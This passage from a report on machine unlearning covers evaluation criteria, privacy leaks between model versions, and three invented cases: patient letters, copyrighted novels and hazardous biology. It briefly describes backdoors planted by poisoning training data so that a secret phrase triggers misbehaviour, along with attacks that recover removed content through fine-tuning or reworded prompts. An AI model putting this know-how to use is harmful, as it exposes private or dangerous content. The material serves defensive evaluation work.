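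The finding on disclosure has a firmer basis, because Lin and colleagues prove that an auditor gets a higher payoff in the game by announcing the number of inspections in advance. The auditor can always announce the number they would have chosen in secret, so disclosure cannot leave them worse off, whatever the detection formula. In the simulations, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563 per cent and the company's by up to 41 per cent.

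If the auditor gives enough weight to fines and costs, it maximizes its payoff by announcing fewer inspections, and the company responds by unlearning less. A regulator that depends on fines for its budget would therefore have a reason to accept weaker unlearning.

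## Choose among the criteria and word the claim

Some criteria conflict, so few removals can meet them all. Whoever carries out or judges a removal has to choose the criteria that fit its purpose, set pass marks before testing, and claim no more than the results support.

### Suppressing an answer and looking never trained

The further a method lowers an answer's probability, the less the model resembles one that never learned it. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then compared unlearned versions with models trained without those people. For the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, the never-taught version gave the right city an average log-probability of −11.4. RMU lowered this by another 8, making the city about 3,000 times less likely, and NPO lowered it by 23 to 46. Part of the drop under NPO was general damage, since the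 method also lowered the probability of answers about people no version had learned about, and the rest was specific to the forget set.

An outsider who can read these probabilities could tell that somebody had unlearned the city, and might recover it, as with the unlearned postcodes described earlier. Either outcome would defeat a privacy request. A safety team that only wants to stop people from getting dangerous answers only has to prevent recovery.

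Kaleem also froze the lower layers of some models during unlearning, so that the facts were certain to survive. The answers these models gave barely distinguished them from never-taught models, but linear probes and relearning tests could tell them apart. In the NPO models, probes found about as much trace of the cities as in a never-taught model, but the NPO models relearned the cities faster. If the adversary will have the weights, the relearning result should count for more than the probe result, because the adversary can train the model further.

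### Resistance to recovery and retained ability

Methods that make content hard to recover often damage the rest of the model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* scored six methods on forgetting, resistance to recovery and reasoning, and none did well on all three. On facts from Wikidata, PALU scored 93 per cent for forgetting and 87 per cent for resistance, but it halved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's performance on a reasoning test. RMU kept 99 per cent of the model's original performance on that test but left the facts easy to recover.

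*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports a similar conflict in longer conversations, where stronger unlearning was more robust but reduced the model's abilities more. Six versions of gradient ascent and NPO lowered a Llama model's general-knowledge accuracy from 57 per cent to between 25 and 30 per cent, when guessing would score 25 per cent.

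The size of the trade-off depends on the method. The best combination that Xiao and colleagues tested kept relearning close to chance and lowered the general knowledge score by less than half a point. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that how far the weights move from the original is a poor predictor of robustness, and that which weights move matters more. Its method still trades some ability for robustness, though it beat strong alternatives at every matched level of ability.

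A developer should therefore first decide how much loss of ability is acceptable, then look for the most robust method within that limit. Kaleem, for example, required accuracy of at most 15 per cent on the forget set, accuracy above 80 per cent of its original value on the retain set, and a rise of at most a fifth in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained data never met all three limits. When NPO at first missed the perplexity limit on Qwen3, Kaleem relaxed the limit, disclosed the change, and reported those results separately. A developer who misses a limit should do the same.

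### What a before-and-after comparison reveals about other people

The simplest way to check a removal is to run the same queries on the old and new models and compare the answers. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual-View Inference Attack* that anyone who can do this can also learn about the people whose data were retained. The model has memorised the retained examples, so its confidence on them hardly changes when other data are removed, whereas its confidence on examples it never saw changes more. An attacker can use that difference to guess who is in the training data.

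Even exact retraining can make the retained data easier to identify as training data. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) retrained an image classifier without some of its photographs. An ordinary membership test flagged 72 per cent of the retained photographs as training data before the removal and at least 83 per cent after it. An attack that used both the original and retrained models flagged 95 per cent.

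Those percentages don't count false alarms. The F1 score does, and by that measure the attack scored 93 per cent for the retained photographs in that dataset but only 64 per cent in another. Guessing among removed, retained and unseen examples would score about 33 per cent there. The attack scored 74 per cent overall on a small language model that had memorised heavily. That model was 99 per cent accurate on its training sentences and 46 per cent accurate on new ones. When neither the old nor the new image classifier overfitted, the attack did little better than guessing. The risk is therefore greatest for small fine-tuning sets that a model has been trained on many times.

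Fu and colleagues also tested defences on a small image classifier. Returning only the predicted label, without probabilities, lowered the attack's score from 63 to 53 per cent and did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the score to 44 per cent but reduced accuracy by 5 points. Differential privacy made the attack no better than guessing but reduced accuracy by 21 points.

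The owner can also take the old version down and let only an auditor compare it with the new one. Handling requests in batches leaves fewer versions to compare. But Fu and colleagues found that their attack became more accurate as the forget set grew, so batching alone does not solve the problem.

### When the retrained answer exposes someone else

Sometimes the retrained result itself leaks data, and a better unlearning method would only reproduce that result more faithfully. Suppose five people submit the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and a service publishes the median, 5. The person who submitted 9 asks for deletion. The service recomputes the median of 1, 3, 5 and 7, taking the lower of the two middle values, and publishes 3, which is the number of someone who did not ask for deletion.

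In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove that for some tasks the exposure is almost total. In their construction, some records describe people and others are blank markers. The task is to approximately answer a batch of counting questions about the people, and the number of markers determines which batch. An algorithm can answer any single batch with differential privacy by adding noise that hides each individual.

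The attacker owns the markers and requests their deletion a few at a time. After each group of deletions, the retrained system has to answer a different batch of queries. Once the attacker has the answers to all the batches, the noise no longer protects anyone's data, and a known method can reconstruct almost every record.

The number of markers can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows. Under stricter privacy settings for the single batch, it must grow faster than $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 1,400 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is one in a million. The proof covers any system that stays accurate after every deletion, however it computes its answers, so every definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies permits the leak.

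The task is artificial, though, and the attacker must see every new release, so the theorem does not show that anyone could extract all of a language model's training data by sending deletion requests. Cohen and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which an attacker deletes points from a clustering program and works out some of the others from how the cluster centres move.

They propose a definition that protects the people who remain. Let $\mathcal{A}(D)$ be the first release and $\mathcal{A}(D,y_1,\dots,y_i)$ the release after the deletion of $y_1$ to $y_i$. The system is $k$-undeleted-safe if some simulator satisfies

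$$\mathrm{Sim}\big(\mathcal{A}(D),y_1,\dots,y_j\big)\approx\big(\mathcal{A}(D),\,\mathcal{A}(D,y_1),\dots,\mathcal{A}(D,y_1,\dots,y_j)\big)$$

for every dataset and every sequence of up to $k$ deletions. In words, anyone who has the first release and the deleted records could have produced the later releases without help, so those releases add nothing about the people who remain. A published sum meets the definition. If the sum is 100 and someone deletes a 7, anyone who knows about the 7 can work out the 93. The median fails it.

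A system that ignores every deletion request also meets the definition. The definition therefore protects only the people whose data remains, and anyone who requests deletion needs a separate criterion.

This conflicts directly with retrain equivalence. In the earlier example of a learner that returns the smallest number, retraining without the 3 gives 4 or 8, which is another person's number. An unlearner with only the model and the forget set has no way to find that number. That is why Radić and colleagues could prove that it cannot match retraining, and it also protects the number's owner. If a model's weights are already public, local unlearning meets Cohen and colleagues' definition because anyone with the old weights and the forget set could run it, but it cannot undo what the old weights revealed.

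*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into a consistency guarantee and a leakage guarantee. An algorithm is retroactive if any two histories that leave the same surviving data from some point on give the same distribution of answers from then on. It is private if adding or removing one update (an insertion or a deletion) hardly changes the distribution of its whole series of answers.

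For sums, histograms and some kinds of clustering, an algorithm can be both private and retroactive with essentially no more error than privacy alone requires. This is not true of counting distinct items. A private algorithm can keep its error small when the data change little, by adding noise in proportion to past changes. One that is also retroactive cannot keep a record of changes that deletions have undone. Over $T$ updates, its error must reach the order of $T^{1/4}$, or around 100 for 100 million updates, even if nobody deletes anything. None of this work covers neural networks, but any removal claim should still describe separately how the new model relates to the surviving data and what the series of published versions reveals.

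### Whether retrain equivalence should remain the ideal

Yoon and colleagues make the best case for keeping retrain equivalence as the ideal even when nobody can check it. They argue that replacing a hard goal with an easier one hides what the developer has not shown. A list of documents and a training procedure also define the target, so nobody has to decide what a model should output.

The target also covers effects that no tester thought to look for. Suppose an attacker planted training examples that make a model misbehave when it reads a secret phrase. A tester who asked about the text of those examples would not find the phrase, but a model that matched one retrained without the examples would not respond to it. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects.

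Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue the opposite. One of their objections is that closeness to a retrained model guarantees nothing about outputs. When they flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, the weights changed by at most 2 per cent overall, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 points. This is a good argument against judging unlearning by the distance between two sets of weights. It does not apply to the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition, which limits how much unlearning and retraining can differ in how often they produce each possible model, and therefore each possible answer. If a retrained model would reveal a phone number 1 per cent of the time, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 with a negligible $\delta$ means the unlearned model would reveal it at most 2.7 per cent of the time.

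Their objection to the retrained model itself is stronger. When they retrained a classifier without certain images, its accuracy on those images fell from 84 to 33 per cent. But when they had each model list enough candidate labels to include the right one about 95 per cent of the time, the retrained model's lists included it almost as often as the original's. Showing that a retrained model would produce the same output does not help a person harmed by that output.

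Alkhatib and colleagues would set limits on the outputs instead. Let $a=1$ if an answer gives the correct content and $a=0$ if it does not. The model passes if

$$\Pr_{\text{retain}}[a=1]\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr_{\text{forget}}[a=0]\ge\beta .$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.99$, the model must answer at least 95 per cent of retained questions correctly and withhold the content on at least 99 per cent of forget-set questions. These thresholds are easy to understand, and checking them requires no retrained model.

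Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that the law may forbid the use of data as well as its disclosure, and that somebody has to define an unacceptable answer. They also concede that the guarantee assumes future questions resemble the tested ones. This assumption is a serious weakness because people who want removed content will deliberately ask unusual questions. They point to statistical methods for handling a change in the questions, but using those methods requires some idea of what the new questions will be.

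Retrain equivalence is worth keeping as the ideal for example removal, where someone objects to the use of their data. A retrained model is also a useful control for leak rates. Retrain equivalence is the wrong ideal when the harm comes from what people can get out of the model, or when the retrained model's answer would expose someone else. Yu and colleagues call retrain equivalence an ill-posed target for local unlearning on a model trained in stages.

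### From purpose to tests

To establish most of the purpose, the evaluator can ask whether the requester would be satisfied with a model that still gave the same answer because it had learned it from other people's documents. If so, the requester wants example removal, and if not, they want the content to be inaccessible, whatever its source.

The next step is to list who might try to recover the content and what they can do. Each row of the table adds to the tests in the row above it.

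| What the adversary can do | Tests for example removal | Tests for content that must be out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Membership tests on each example, against a retrained model or a stated substitute | Repeated sampling through rewording, translation and related facts, against a control |
| Compare the old and new versions | Membership tests on retained examples, using both versions | The same |
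| Fine-tune the model or hold its weights | Relearning speed, against a model that never had the examples | Relearning from part of the forget set and from harmless data, and attempts to restore answers by editing activations |

The developer then uses the inventory to determine which of these tests have a usable reference. If a test has none, the developer can still run it and report the change from the original model, but the claim must not compare the result with retraining. Tests can also disagree, as probes and relearning did in Kaleem's study, so the developer should decide beforehand which test takes precedence.

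If the model fails, retraining is one of three alternatives. It is justified when the complaint is about the use of the data and the records make it possible to rerun every stage that used that data. It is also the better choice when unlearning has badly damaged the model. If only the last stage used the data, rerunning it may take less work than proving that an unlearning method worked.

An output filter is justified when the harm comes only from the model's answers, the owner keeps the weights, and retraining would cost far more than the harm warrants. The filter has to pass the same query tests as an unlearned model. Cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may in some cases justify refusing a request, according to CNIL's *AI and GDPR*. A developer in that position should refuse openly instead of describing a filter as removal.

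Withdrawal is justified when a leak could do serious harm, the adversary can bypass any filter, and retraining is impossible or would take too long. For weights that are still private, withdrawal means not releasing them. This should be the default after a failed test, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Three cases

The following cases and their figures are invented for illustration. Where the pass mark is zero in 300, the true rate could still be up to about 1 per cent for questions drawn at random from the same pool.

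| | A patient's letters | A publisher's novels | Hazardous biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Customers ask questions | Anyone asks questions | Anyone will hold the weights |
| Criteria chosen | Exact removal from the company's own training stage; no disclosure | No long copied passages; ordinary discussion of the books still works | Resistance to recovery; retained general ability |
| Criteria dropped | Match to a model retrained from the start; resistance to relearning | Retrain equivalence; absence from the weights; resistance to relearning | Retrain equivalence; looking never trained; resistance to membership tests |
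| Pass marks | None of 300 prompts reveals any of five private details in ten answers | None of 300 passages yields 50 copied words in a row in 20 answers; at least 95% of plot questions still get a right answer | Accuracy after attack at most 5 points above a control, margin of error included; at most 1 point of general knowledge lost |

A medical-software company has fine-tuned a downloaded language model on 40,000 letters, and a patient asks it to remove her 12 letters. The company has the data and settings from its fine-tuning but no records of the earlier training. It can return to the downloaded weights and repeat the fine-tuning without her letters. This removes their influence exactly from fine-tuning, the one stage the company controls, and doesn't require an unlearning algorithm.

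Before the rerun, the company should search the other letters for copies and quotations. It should also take the old version offline so that customers cannot compare it with the new one. *Less is More* (2026) warns that unlearning usually requires someone to handle the sensitive examples again, which is itself a privacy risk. A rerun avoids most of this handling, although a tester still has to know the five private details.

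The case goes wrong if the new model names the patient's illness and the downloaded model does too, perhaps because a newspaper once interviewed her. Another rerun cannot help. The company then needs a filter, and the patient needs to approach the original developer as well. *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* makes a similar point about databases attached to a model, where the request has to go to whoever added the data. If the original developer retrains, PPC Land reports that it must supply the updated version to its users, and the company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on that. If none of this happens and the model passes, the company can write:

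> We retrained our model from the downloaded version, without your 12 letters and two copies we found. We have deleted the old model. We gave the new model 300 prompts about you, chosen at random from our test list, and collected ten answers to each. None of the answers contained any of five private details from your letters. Up to about 1 per cent of such prompts could still reveal one of these details. We do not know what data the original developer trained on, so we cannot say whether it included information about you.

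A publisher wants to check whether an AI company has removed 200 novels from a model that outsiders can only query. Before the company changed the model, the publisher prompted it with the openings of 300 randomly chosen passages and saved the answers. The model reproduced at least the next 50 words of 45 passages, which shows that the test can detect copying.

The publisher repeats the test after the change and finds no copying. It then asks for the same passages with every tenth word replaced, and nine of them come back. The company had installed a filter that blocks only exact matches. The removal fails, because a reader could easily restore the missing words. Had the altered requests also produced nothing, the publisher could write:

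> In March we gave the service the openings of 300 passages, chosen at random from 200 novels, and collected 20 answers to each. No answer copied 50 or more words in a row, either in the original wording or with every tenth word replaced. In January the service copied 45 of the same passages. The service could still copy up to about 1 per cent of passages under these prompts. We do not know whether the company changed the model or filtered its answers, or whether the weights still contain the novels.

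The last sentence could matter in court. If the judges follow the Munich ruling and treat memorised text in the weights as a copy, this evidence would not settle the claim. The publisher would need the company to let an auditor inspect the unlearning run.

**Hazardous biology.** A developer with incomplete training records plans to publish a model's weights after removing knowledge about pathogens. A filter would not protect published weights. It doesn't matter if the model looks tampered with, so the developer can use strong suppression as long as the model keeps its general abilities.

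The developer has no model that never had the material. As a control, it writes 1,600 questions about harmless biology published after the model's training, matched in difficulty to 1,600 questions about the removed material. It trains copies of the model in 40 ways, on related text that contains none of the answers and on ordinary conversation, and tests both sets of questions each time. The worst result is 30 per cent on the removed material against 29 on the control. With the margin of error, the true difference could be as high as 4.2 points, which is inside the limit of 5. The developer can then write:

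> We fine-tuned copies of this model in 40 ways, using up to 5 million tokens each. The highest accuracy on 1,600 four-choice questions about the removed material was 30 per cent, compared with 29 per cent on comparable questions about findings published after training. General-knowledge accuracy fell by 0.6 points. We have not tested longer training or whether the model helps people who already have relevant documents. We do not claim that the weights contain none of this knowledge, or that the model matches one trained without it.

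Before publishing, the developer should also ask biologists to try to get practical help from the model with documents of their own.

Now suppose that 39 of the attacks fail and the fortieth, which trains the model on ordinary conversation at a higher learning rate, raises accuracy to 52 per cent. The average over all 40 would still look good, but an attacker needs only the one that works. The developer should keep the weights private. It can offer the model through a filtered service, or train a new one on data without the dangerous material. If it patches the model instead, it needs to test the patched model with a new set of attacks, because a patch that stops the fortieth attack may not stop others.
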